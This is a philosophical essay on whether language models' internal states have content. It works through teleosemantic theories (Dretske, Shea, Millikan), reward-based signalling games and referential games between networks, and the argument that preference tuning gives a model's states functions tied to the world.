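In Fred Dretske's information-based theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates a condition if, in the relevant surroundings, it occurs only when the condition holds. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but not in a place where squirrels also ring it. The theory does not give one clear answer about what the frog's state represents. If a few of the specks in ancestral ponds were inedible, the state never strictly indicated food, so the remaining candidate is small, dark, moving things. If every speck was edible, the state indicated both, and its function could be to indicate either.

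Dretske discussed a similar problem in bacteria that cannot live in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that guide them down to oxygen-free sediment, and someone holding a bar magnet above them can lure them up to their deaths. This is a mistake only if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. In 1986 Dretske proposed requiring that an animal be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If any number of new cues can come to produce a state, there is no fixed list of cues that the state could represent instead of the thing itself. Barry Loewer objected that the list is finite because learning stops when the animal dies.

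Nicholas Shea combines information with the idea of a task. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, Shea requires the system to exploit a relation between its state and the world, that is, to use the state because of the information it carries. The relation can be a correlation or a similarity of structure, like that between a map and a region. The task is to produce outcomes that natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. For the frog, that outcome is swallowing food. The frog's state correlates both with specks and with food at a certain place, but the correlation with food explains more directly why snapping there succeeded. Shea's theory therefore seems to give the state a content close to the one Millikan's theory gives it, which is food at that location.

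### Reward within one lifetime

The frog's snap is inborn, and its state gets its function from what happened to its ancestors. A language model has no ancestors in this sense, so if its states have functions, training must supply them. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) is about animals that learn for themselves. By then he no longer thought that learning was necessary for having any content at all, but he still thought it was necessary for the kind of content that explains what an animal does. His account has three conditions:

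1. The internal state already carries information about some condition in the world.
2. Reward depends on acting suitably when that condition holds.
3. The state comes to control the behaviour because it carries that information.

Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* gives an example of how an animal could meet these conditions. Someone puts a rat in a new place with edible red things and inedible blue things. One neuron in the rat's brain tends to fire at red things and another at blue things. Both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat feed. The rat gets food when it tries a red thing and nothing when it tries a blue one. As a result, its brain keeps the connection from the first neuron and eliminates the connection from the second.

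The first neuron's firing carried information about food before the rat had eaten anything there. The rat got its reward only by feeding when food was present. If the neuron had fired at random, feeding whenever it fired would have brought no special benefit. The information therefore helps explain why this neuron now controls feeding.

The third condition is the most demanding. If a surgeon had connected the neuron to the feeding response by accident, the neuron would still carry information about food and still make the rat feed, but the fact that it carried this information would not explain why it made the rat feed. The same would be true if the connection had survived in a rat that got food regardless of what it did.

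Dretske distinguishes why the rat starts feeding now from why the neuron's firing leads to feeding rather than to running away. The rat starts feeding now because a red thing has just appeared, while the firing leads to feeding because of the earlier rewards. The second explanation is the one that involves content, since the rewards established the connection because of what the firing indicated.

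None of this requires an intention. The rat does not intend its neuron to stand for food, and neither does anyone else. An experimenter who hands out the food presumably has some purpose, but the three conditions concern only whether reward depended on suitable action. A car's fuel gauge, by contrast, gets its function from its designers.

In a later example, Dretske imagines that a storm in a junkyard assembles an exact replica of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Dretske holds that the gauge is not broken, because nobody designed it to do anything it now fails to do.

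He takes the same view of Swampman, a physical duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson produced by a chance collision of particles. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did, but without a history his states would have no functions, and so no content. Many people find this hard to believe. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about strange cases cannot reveal what content is, just as people who knew no chemistry could not have discovered by intuition whether XYZ was water. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise accept that if an untrained language model's random starting parameters happened to match those of a trained one, its states would not be about anything. But they think even a short period of further training would begin to give those states functions.

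Garson and Papineau claim that new content can arise within a lifetime on either of two theories of content. They say that the surviving connection's activity in the rat example represents something edible on the orthodox view and something red on Neander's view. The example does not settle which theory is right.

Dretske's definition of indication is a problem for his account because it requires that a state never occur without what it indicates. Suppose only nine in ten of the red things are edible. The rat would probably still learn to eat them, but the neuron's firing would not have indicated food. Fodor doubted that animals often learn from perfect signals. A looser definition would require only that the firing make food more likely, say by raising its probability from 50 to 90 per cent. In his earlier work, Dretske argued against loosening the definition. Without some loosening, though,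 the account would apply to few real animals, and probably to no model trained on the mixed-quality text that people write.

### Does gradient training select anything?

The rat's brain kept one connection and eliminated another. A program that trains a neural network usually keeps just one set of parameters and repeatedly adjusts it by a rule called gradient descent:

s → s − η∇L.

Here s is the list of parameters and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The program calculates which small change would reduce the loss and makes that change. It does not produce variants of the network and discard the worse ones, so if functions require selection, it is not obvious that this process can provide them.

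Justine Kingsbury argued in 2008 that selection requires reproduction. Without it, there is only sorting, as when a person considers two hypotheses and keeps one. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but this does not give any rock a function. Garson and Papineau answer that requiring reproduction is arbitrary. Synapses, the connections between neurons, do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of their effects.

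Garson excludes the rocks by requiring a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. Rocks do not meet this requirement because whether one persists does not affect whether another does. He also distinguishes neural selection from neural construction, in which activity strengthens a synapse. Almost any synapse that is often active grows stronger, so if strengthening were enough to give a synapse a function, almost every synapse would have one. To acquire a function, a synapse has to gain an advantage over another synapse because of its own effects.

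This gives a sceptic about neural networks two arguments. First, gradient descent has no population of competing networks, so a network that improves by a calculated step has not beaten any actual rival. Second, the changes gradient descent makes are directed, as they are in neural construction.

The first argument is weaker if the rivals can be parts of the same network. Suppose a toy network has two parameters, u and v, and its output is u + v, which should be 1. The loss is ½(1 − u − v)² and the learning rate η is 0.1. If both parameters start at zero, the first step raises each by 0.1. If u starts at 0.9 and v at zero, the first step raises v by only 0.01, because little error remains. One parameter therefore changes less when the other has already reduced the error, which resembles the interaction that Garson requires. But neither parameter disappears, and it is debatable whether a number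 that grows more than another has been "retained" in its place.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also looks for variation inside the network. It treats the random starting weights as an abundance of patterns. In its account, gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce the error and weakens the others. This account fits the idea of winning out over alternatives better than a comparison between whole networks does.

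In reply to the second argument, Goldstein and Levinstein grant that, unlike changes to a network's weights, mutations are random. They think this does not matter, because both processes optimise something and so create a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of a goal. This reply may be inadequate, because the loss provides a standard for the network's outputs, while a theory of content needs a standard for particular states inside the network. A system can have a goal without each of its parts having a function.

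A more radical answer is that selection needs no population. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) gives three conditions for such selection: the features of a system vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. Arthur illustrates the power of this process with a single lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to reach a given phrase, but keeping every correct letter would reduce that to about ten minutes.

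Arthur argues that gradient descent meets the three standard conditions for evolution when each step uses a random sample of the training data. The sampling makes the changes vary. Parameters change quickly when they are far from the best values and slowly when they are near them, so good values last longer. The small step size keeps each state similar to the last. One objection is that the gradient biases the variation. Arthur replies that animal breeding also biases variation and still meets the conditions.

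Unlike a breeder, who chooses among animals that already exist, the training program uses the gradient to predict the effect of a change before any network has it. This difference matters for how a feature first appears, but less for why it lasts. Once the program has made a change, the altered network produces new outputs, and later steps tend to reverse the change if it increases the loss. A feature that survives thousands of steps has therefore probably survived partly because of what it did. Some philosophers of biology tie a trait's function to the recent selection that maintains it rather than to its origin, which is how they explain why a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight.

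Arthur's conditions may still be too weak for a theory of functions. A stick drifting in a stream might meet them, because it changes position irregularly, stays longer in some places than in others, and moves a little at a time. But the stick was one of the examples that seemed to show why functions need something more. Arthur is trying to explain how complex adaptations arise, and does not claim in the paper that everything cumulative selection preserves has a function or a content.

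We can make some progress without deciding what to call selection, because Dretske's third condition concerns an explanation. A state must have come to control the output because of the information it carried. Suppose a state h equals 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and that the correct output t is also either 1 or −1. The network multiplies h by a weight w to produce its output, and the loss is ½(t − wh)². Gradient descent then changes w by

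ηh(t − wh).

If w starts at zero, the first change is ηht, which raises the weight when h matches t and lowers it when they differ. If they match in 90 per cent of examples, the average change is 0.8η. If they match only half the time, the average change is zero. The state comes to control the output only because it carries information about the correct output.

This is a strong reason to think that gradient training can do what reward does in Dretske's account, whether or not it resembles natural selection. But the calculation assumes that h already carries the information. When a network learns from scratch, the same training makes a state informative and connects it to the output. Dretske's account, in which a state carries information before learning connects it to the output, fits preference tuning better, because preference tuning starts with a model whose states pre-training has already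 shaped.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related objection. Teleosemantics explains what determines the content of states in a system that already uses them to guide behaviour. If we also use it to explain how representation first arose, we assume the organisation we wanted to explain. The objection is fair, but it concerns only the origin of representation and does not show that states lack content once a network's outputs depend on them.

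Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, defends a version of teleosemantics that avoids the dispute about copies and populations. Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. Demski starts by noting that a map and its territory tell us equally much about each other, so information alone cannot explain why the map is about the territory and not the reverse. Demski's explanation is that the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit the territory and leaves the territory alone.

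Gradient descent counts as optimisation, so this version applies easily to neural networks. It is harder to say what the optimisation was for. Demski recognises that liars choose their words for their effect on a listener rather than for their accuracy, yet the words still have their ordinary meaning. Demski explains this by appealing to the wider community of speakers, who maintain the meanings of words.

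The states inside a network have no such community to maintain their meanings. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, and makes them accurate about something only where accuracy helps to reduce it. If the loss comes from raters' judgements, a state might reduce it by matching either the facts about Canberra or what the raters believe about it.

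## Signals that gain meaning from reward alone

The simplest models of learning by reward have no raters and no earlier language, so nobody's beliefs about the facts can affect the result. David Lewis introduced the basic model in *Convention* (1969), which defended the idea that words have meaning by convention. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) explain in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that Lewis began with easy examples, including the lantern signals of the American revolutionary Paul Revere, in which one light meant an approach by land and two meant an approach by sea.

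In a Lewis signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world but can only send a signal. A receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one suitable act, and both players win if the receiver chooses it. The smallest version has two equally likely states, two acts, and two signals, A and B. The players can win every time with either of two codes, one that pairs A with state 1 and B with state 2, and one that reverses the pairing.

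Lewis's players choose rationally and know this about each other, so they might well intend their signals to mean something. Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with evolution and simple learning. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) note that such learners need not know that they are coordinating, or even that they are in a communication game. Whoever sets up the game decides which act suits which state, but not what each signal will stand for.

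### Learning with urns

The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. A round has four steps:

1. Chance picks state 1 or state 2, as if by tossing a coin.
2. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that state and sends the signal marked on it.
3. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it.
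4. Both players put their balls back. If the act suits the state, each player also adds another ball of the same kind to the same urn.

Suppose the first win comes by chance in state 1, with signal A and act 1. The sender is now more likely to send A in state 1, and the receiver is more likely to answer A with act 1. The win also makes B the better signal for state 2, because A now leads to the right act there only one time in three, while B still does so half the time.

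After two such wins and two wins with B in state 2, the sender's urn for state 1 holds three A balls and one B ball, and the urn for state 2 holds one A and three Bs. The probability that the state is 1, given that the sender has sent A, is then

P(state 1 | A) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75.

Before the signal it was 0.5. To measure what a signal conveys about a state, Skyrms takes the logarithm, to base 2, of the new probability divided by the old one. Averaging these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities, gives the information in A:

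0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits.

Signal A carried no information at the start of the game, and it would carry 1 bit under a perfect code. The receiver's urns have changed in the same way as the sender's, so the players now win with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, up from 0.5.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, including Skyrms, proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that this process leads to perfect signalling. With probability 1, the proportion of rounds the players win tends to 1, and each of the two codes is equally likely to emerge. This was not obvious, because the game also has "babbling" equilibria, in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. The players then win half the time, and neither can do better by changing alone.

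The proof uses the quantity

Q = x(1,A) · x(2,B) − x(1,B) · x(2,A),

where x(1,A) is the proportion of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the urn for state 1, and so on. Q is zero when A is equally likely in both states. It is 1/4 under one perfect code, −1/4 under the other and 1/8 in the example above. Argiento and colleagues showed that until the players reach a perfect code, the expected drift in Q has the same sign as Q. Random draws push the players away from zero, and any lean towards one code then tends to grow.

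In Dretske's account of learning, a state carries information before reward gives it control over behaviour. Here, reward produces both the information in A and the receiver's response to it.

### More states and unequal chances

With three states, three signals and three acts, the players can settle on a poor code. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) gives an example. The sender uses A in states 1 and 2, and either B or C in state 3. The receiver answers A with act 1 or act 2 at random, and answers B or C with act 3. They always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 2/3. If only the sender changed, using A, B and C for states 1, 2 and 3, the receiver would still answer B with act 3, and the success rate would fall to 1/2.

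Barrett and Zollman ran each game 1,000 times, for a million rounds per run, and counted a run as a failure if its final success rate was below 80 per cent. The failure rate was 9.6 per cent with three states, 21.9 per cent with four, and 59.4 per cent with eight. Argiento and colleagues had left open whether players could keep using an imperfect code forever or would eventually abandon it. Hu and colleagues proved that they can keep using it forever, although their expected success never falls on average as they learn.

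In the three-state example, signal A means something like "state 1 or state 2". The "or" correctly describes how both players use the signal, whereas in the disjunction problem an "or" in the content counted against a theory.

Even with two states, signalling can fail to develop if one state is more likely than the other. If state 1 comes up nine times in ten, a receiver who always performs act 1 wins 90 per cent of rounds while ignoring the signal. In simulations by Argiento and colleagues, the players sometimes ended up this way. Barrett and Zollman point out that the urn rule has no penalty for failure, so lost rounds do not weaken a habit that usually succeeds.

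When Barrett and Zollman changed the learning rule to add two balls after each success and remove one after each failure, the share of eight-state runs in the highest band of success rates rose from 41 to 89 per cent. Rewarding the right act is therefore not always enough to produce a good code, because much depends on how the players learn from the reward.

### When a signal is false

For Skyrms, a signal's content is how it changes probabilities. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, call this informational content and argue that signals also have another kind. Suppose the sender uses a perfect code but the receiver always performs the worst possible act. The signals would be useless, yet they would carry as much information as they would if the receiver acted well.

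Informational content also does not allow for error. With the urns above, the sender uses A in state 2 a quarter of the time. But if A's content is that state 1 has a probability of 0.75 and state 2 a probability of 0.25, A is not false on those occasions. Birch raises the same problem for Skyrms in *Propositional content in signalling systems*.

Shea and colleagues argue that a signal's functional content depends on which state of the world helps explain why the sender and receiver keep behaving as they do. For example, a vervet monkey's snake alarm sends other monkeys running for the trees. Running is useful when there is a snake, so the call means that there is a snake, even if most calls are false alarms. Functional content is similar to a selected function, but it belongs to a signal between a sender and a receiver.

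On this definition, a signal has functional content only once the players have reached an equilibrium that selection or learning maintains. Signal A in the worked example would not have functional content yet, because the urns are still changing, but Birch's proposal allows content before equilibrium. On either view, A can be false, because the urn for state 2 never loses its original A ball. The sender can therefore still send A in the wrong state, though this becomes less and less likely.

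### A statement or an instruction

Under a perfect code, signal A occurs exactly when the world is in state 1 and the receiver performs act 1, so it could mean either "the world is in state 1" or "do act 1". Lewis noticed this in 1969, and Michael Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* describes such signals as seeming hybrids of assertions and directives. The difference matters for reference because the order "Hide!" is not about a hawk, even if people give it only when they see one.

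Simon Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* distinguishes the two kinds of signal by which player has to deliberate. Chen (2025) illustrates this in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* with predator warnings. If a predator is attacking from the air, the receiver has no time to think, so the sender should work out what to do and the signal is an instruction. If the predator is still some way off, the sender can report it and let the receiver choose a suitable tree. Kevin Zollman objected that the signals in Huttegger's model still carry perfect information about both the state and the act.

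In Zollman's game, one sender has two receivers who must perform different acts. If the sender sends both the same signal and they respond differently, the signal identifies the state but not the act, so it is a statement. If the sender sends them different signals and each signal always produces its own act, each signal identifies the act but not the state, so it is an instruction.

Chen wanted a single code that contains both statements and commands and marks the difference, as English does with "The door is closed" and "Close the door". In Chen's game, a message has two parts. One identifies a feature of the state, and the other marks whether this feature alone determines the best act or the receiver must also check something the sender cannot observe. Simulated players can learn to use the parts this way, but only about a third of the pairs that reached an optimal code did. The others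 succeeded just as often with codes in which the parts had no separate meanings.

In the two-state game, each win rewards both the signal's match with the state and its match with the act, so the rewards cannot favour reading the signal as about one rather than the other. They could do so only in a game where a signal can match one without the other, like Zollman's.

### Networks that pick out pictures

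Whoever sets up the urn game decides what counts as a state, so if A is about a state at all, it has to be about state 1, state 2 or both. Pictures have no fixed list of states. A photograph of a beaver shows a beaver, a mammal, an expanse of brown and thousands of other things a signal might track.

In a referential game, a sender network produces a symbol for a target picture, and a receiver network must pick that picture out from others. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied an early version in *How agents see things*. Both networks received the same two pictures of different kinds of thing, and the sender chose one of 100 symbols. If the receiver picked the target, both got a reward of 1. In a second version, the sender and receiver had different pictures of the same two kinds of thing, so they could not rely on the details of a single photograph.

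After training, the researchers replaced the vectors computed from the pictures with vectors of random numbers. Senders and receivers trained on the same pictures still succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and those trained on different pictures 87 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers also compared which pictures each network represented as similar. In the same-picture version, the sender's and receiver's similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those of the original picture vectors. The sender represented two avocados as very different, and a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly identical.

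So networks can win without symbols for beavers or avocados. Their symbols still carried information, since the receiver could not have found the target among the random vectors without them. When the researchers swapped the target with the other vector, the sender's most probable symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. A symbol may have meant something like "the one with more of a certain low-level property", a description that can fit noise as well as photographs.

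Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) prove in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* that the game permits messages that group unlike pictures together. Suppose there are only two messages and four pictures, numbered 0, 1, 10 and 11 so that similar pictures have close numbers. A sender could use one message for 0 and 1 and the other for 10 and 11, or it could group 0 with 11 and 1 with 10. If the receiver knows the grouping and chooses between the target and one picture drawn at random, it wins three times in four either way, so the reward doesn't favor grouping similar pictures.

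The result changes if the receiver must reconstruct the picture from the message alone and loses more the further its reconstruction is from the original. The receiver's best answer is the average of the pictures that share the message, which gives an average squared error of 0.25 for the sensible grouping and 25.25 for the other. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every optimal code for this task groups similar pictures. So the meaning of a signal depends on exactly what the reward measures.

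In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) used a newer vision network and again found that agents could communicate about noise. They then added a penalty that stopped the agents' representations from drifting away from the original picture vectors, but the agents still did better than chance on noise. The agents also got no better at telling apart pairs such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree.

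*Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence that the agents' messages captured higher-level features of objects as well as low-level features of the images. The messages were vectors rather than symbols, and in training the receiver had to find the target among 64 pictures. The number of alternatives may partly explain why the messages captured higher-level features, since a crude comparison that separates two pictures will often fail to separate one from 63 others.

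In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) measured how much a message reveals about its picture. The sender produced eight tokens from a vocabulary of 256. They trained an image generator to recreate pictures from these messages, then compared the results with the originals on a scale where identical pictures score 1. The messages scored 0.247, random tokens 0.022 and captions written by people 0.438. Two other measures of similarity gave the same order.

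The messages clearly reflected what was in the pictures, but not in much detail. With 32 randomly chosen pictures, the receiver found the target 98.8 per cent of the time. When the other 31 were those most similar to the target, accuracy fell to 71.4 per cent.

### Learning words that already refer

A network can also learn to respond to words that people already use. For *Show me the cup*, Boleda, Padó and Baroni (2016) trained a network directly on acts of reference. It received a noun such as "cup" and between two and five pictures. If exactly one picture showed a cup, the network had to point to it. If no picture showed a cup, or more than one did, it had to "protest", because "the cup" would not pick out a single thing.

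The network was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random answers. A version that started with no information about the words from text reached 65 per cent but took more than twice as long to train. In a second experiment, each object also had a verbal description, such as a bill that someone is spending, and the network was right 69 per cent of the time. A network trained with the pictures shuffled among the objects reached only 50 per cent, so the full network used what was in the pictures.

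Boleda and colleagues' network worked with English words rather than creating its own code. English speakers had already settled what "cup" refers to, and people's labels determined which pictures counted as cups. This made it much harder for the network to succeed by grouping pictures arbitrarily, but it also meant that the standard of success came from people.

The signalling games need no such labels. A program compares the receiver's act with the state, or the chosen picture with the target, so the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion. In the urn game, for example, the players add a ball only if the act suits the state. In human feedback, the reward depends on what the rater thinks, so a rater who believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia would strengthen the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

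## The argument that human feedback connects a model's states to the world

Raters with false beliefs can strengthen false sentences, but raters who know the facts and prefer accurate answers will mostly strengthen true ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such feedback can make a model's internal states be about the world. They first made the argument in a 2023 preprint and published a revised version in 2026. It has four steps:

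1. A language model's internal states carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the text it learned from.
2. Preference tuning for factual accuracy selects some of these states because they carry that information.
3. A state represents something if it carries information about it and a process of selection has given it the function of doing so.
4. When such states help to cause an output, the output is about the world too.

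Step 3 is a form of teleosemantics, so anyone who rejects teleosemantic theories can reject the argument at that step. The other steps are claims about language models, and step 2 introduces feedback.

### Information that arrives through text

A text-only model has never had direct contact with Canberra, but many people who wrote about the city have lived there or have read someone who did. They wrote that it was the capital because it was, so a model state that responds to their writing carries information about the city through a chain of people and texts, much as most people's thoughts about ancient cities do. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that text-only models differ substantially from people because they depend on such chains for everything.

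The arrangement of words can also reflect the arrangement of things. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and words for closely related things tend to appear close together. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that a system that learns only the form of a text still learns something about what the text describes.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut near the speaker. But the Canberra case needs a different correlation, between what people write about Australia's capital and which city is the capital. That correlation can be strong even if most of the writers were on another continent. It is imperfect, since some people write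 that the capital is Sydney.

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as the easy part of the argument, because every effect carries some information about its causes. It is harder to show that training gave any state the function of carrying such information.

### Two answers and one update

They distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and the text alone determines whether a prediction is right. An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly, and whether it succeeds can depend on the world.

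Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example starts with a model that already follows instructions. Judges rank pairs of responses solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and developers use DPO to train the model on the rankings. They give no numbers, but we can work through the example with the sentences "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

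Let β be 0.1, the value that *Breaking the Chain* (2026) lists for its own DPO training. The loss for this pair again starts at 0.693, because training has not yet moved the model π away from the starting model π₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the gradient of this loss. For a single pair, it implies that training moves the parameters in the direction

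βσ(s(b) − s(a)) · [∇log π(a|x) − ∇log π(b|x)].

Here a is the Canberra sentence, b is the Sydney sentence and x is the prompt. The score s(y) is β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), which measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a response y. The part in square brackets is the direction that makes a more probable and b less probable, and the weight before it scales the update. Both scores start at zero, so the first weight is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05.

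The weight shrinks very slowly as the model learns to separate the two sentences. The odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" have to grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, before the weight falls to 0.025. If training on other pairs had pushed the model towards Sydney, the weight would rise above 0.05, but never beyond 0.1.

To see which internal states the update favours, note that the two sentences differ only in their last word. The update therefore acts on whatever makes the model favour one city's name over the other's. Suppose two states do this. State c depends on which city the training text described as the capital, and state f on which city it mentioned most often. Each has the value 1 if it favours the right answer and −1 if it favours the wrong one. Let the logarithm of the odds in favour of the right answer be

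uc + vf,

where the weights u and v determine how much influence each state has. With a learning rate η, the first update changes u by 0.05ηc and v by 0.05ηf.

In the Australian case, c is 1. If the text mentions Sydney more often than Canberra, f is −1. The update then raises u and lowers v by the same amount, so the model relies more on the state that carries information about capitals. In a comparison between Paris and Lyon as the capital of France, both states favour Paris, so the update raises both weights. If eight pairs in ten are like the French one and two are like the Australian one, the average change is 0.05η for u and 0.03η for v. Training would therefore also strengthen the state that tracks fame, even though raters preferred the accurate answer every time.

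In the example, c gains influence because it matches the facts about capitals, which supports step 2. But how selectively c gains influence depends on which comparisons the developers included. The calculation also can't be used to distinguish which city is the capital from which city people describe as the capital, because c has the same value either way.

If c does acquire the function of tracking capitals, it can also fail to track them. A model that answers "Sydney" because c has taken the wrong value has misrepresented Australia's capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a model can hallucinate, or produce fluent falsehoods, and still have content, as long as training selected some of its states for carrying information about the world.

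They consider factual accuracy the clearest case, but think other common aims of preference tuning also depend on the world. Whether advice is helpful depends on whether it works, and whether it is harmless depends on its consequences. Even instruction tuning might supply worldly functions, because following an instruction often requires getting facts right.

They accept an odd consequence of step 4, which is that if an output gets its meaning from the states behind it, a reader can misinterpret the output by taking it to mean something other than what the model represented. If c tracked which city has the parliament, the model's word "capital" might mean "city with the parliament", although the English word does not. Someone who thinks that a model's words inherit their meanings from public English would say instead that "capital" has its ordinary meaning and that the model sometimes uses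 the word wrongly.

### How feedback changes the task

In 2021, Butlin had already connected content with a system's task. He argued that GPT-3, which was trained only to continue text, had a purely linguistic function and so needed to represent only facts about words. A chatbot built to assess patients would have the function of finding out what was wrong with them. States about rashes or headaches would help it do that, even if it received only text. For Butlin, such a function comes from the performance that guided the system's makers. Coelho Mollo and Millière look instead at what training strengthened, which could differ from what the makers wanted.

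Williams reaches a similar conclusion from a theory based on structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Such correspondences are easy to find, and many are accidental. A correspondence contributes to content only if the system's processing responds to the internal relations and the system's success depends on how well those relations match the external ones. What counts as success depends on what stabilised the system's behaviour in the past.

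Williams illustrates this with a story in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people hear the news, and nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". That answer still succeeds if the model's task is to predict the most likely next word, because most people still write "Warsaw", but it fails if the task is to name the capital. Williams assigns the prediction task to a model that has had only pre-training, because the falsity of a likely sentence would make no difference to pre-training. After RLHF, the task can be to answer truthfully, because raters rejected some answers for being false and those judgements shaped the model.

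The example also shows that a history of feedback may not settle which task a model was trained to do. Raters made all their comparisons while Warsaw was the capital, so their choices fit both the task of naming the present capital and the task of naming the city that was the capital at the time of training. "Warsaw" is an error after the move only if the task was the first one. To choose between the two, we would need evidence that the raters' choices had changed as facts changed, or a further principle like those philosophers use in the case of the frog.

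Williams also asks what experiments could show. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that a model answered questions about capitals by adding a certain vector to its activations, which turned a state that would have produced "Poland" into one that produced "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other contexts, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu", though the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. So some models respond to relations among their vectors, but those relations might reflect either the geography of capitals or the statistics of the words.

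To separate these possibilities, Williams proposes altering a model's activations in two ways, one bringing them closer to the real pattern of countries and capitals and the other to the pattern of which names occur together. The patterns differ where a country's name appears more often with another city than with its capital, as may be true of Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. If the model relies on the real pattern, the first alteration should improve its performance more. A model tuned by RLHF would perform well by giving true answers, and a purely pre-trained model by giving answers that are probable in human text.

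The closest experiment Williams discusses is a 2023 one by Chen, Gan and colleagues. They pushed models' activations for a city's name away from the values that matched the city's true latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming its country. But the models had only been pre-trained, so by Williams's standard the researchers should have measured the probability of the answers rather than their truth. They also did not compare this effect with the effect of disturbing a match between activations and word statistics.

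### Could pre-training be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can sometimes give states a worldly function. Because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, a model would need fewer parameters to track the situation and work out which words are likely to follow than to memorise sequences of words. They connect this with a 2024 result by Delétang and colleagues that minimising the next-token loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text as efficiently as possible.

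This gives a reason to expect such states, but does not show that a particular network has them. Othello-GPT, the model whose activations let a probe read the position on an Othello board, provides more direct evidence. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that the model encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. To test whether the model used this information, they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in its activations, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

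The encoded position affected the predictions, and the loss rewarded accurate predictions, so training plausibly kept the encoding because it matched the board. But Coelho Mollo and Millière treat games as a special case, because Othello has a fixed set of pieces and exact rules, while few rigid rules govern ordinary text. They therefore expect pre-training to supply worldly functions only in limited domains.

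Williams describes a similar possibility with capitals. A model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography could start from a representation of the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. The answer would be false, but the model would have used a state about the facts to predict it. A model could also do without such a state by learning directly which names tend to occur together. Pre-training does not favor true sentences as such, because the model is also trained to predict the false ones in the text, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia."

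Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that selection may happen while a model reads a prompt. In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick showed models a few colour words with their coordinates in a numerical colour space and asked for the coordinates of others, such as "cyan". The right answer depends on the colour. On one theory, the model works out the task from the examples and then adjusts its activations to perform it, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe as selecting activation patterns. Calling this selection is a big stretch, because the parameters do not change and the activations last only as long as the exchange, so no pattern persists because it succeeded earlier. The ability to pick up tasks from examples does have a suitable history of selection, but that selection happened in pre-training.

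### The same parameters with another history

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an untrained model that matched a trained one by chance would have no content, because nothing in its past would make some of its outputs successes and others failures.

They also consider a case they call Lucky Pre-Training. One model goes through pre-training and then preference tuning. A second goes through pre-training only but, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with exactly the same parameters. They hold that the second model has only whatever content pre-training can supply. If a state in the first model got its function, and so its content, from preference tuning, the corresponding state in the second model lacks that content.

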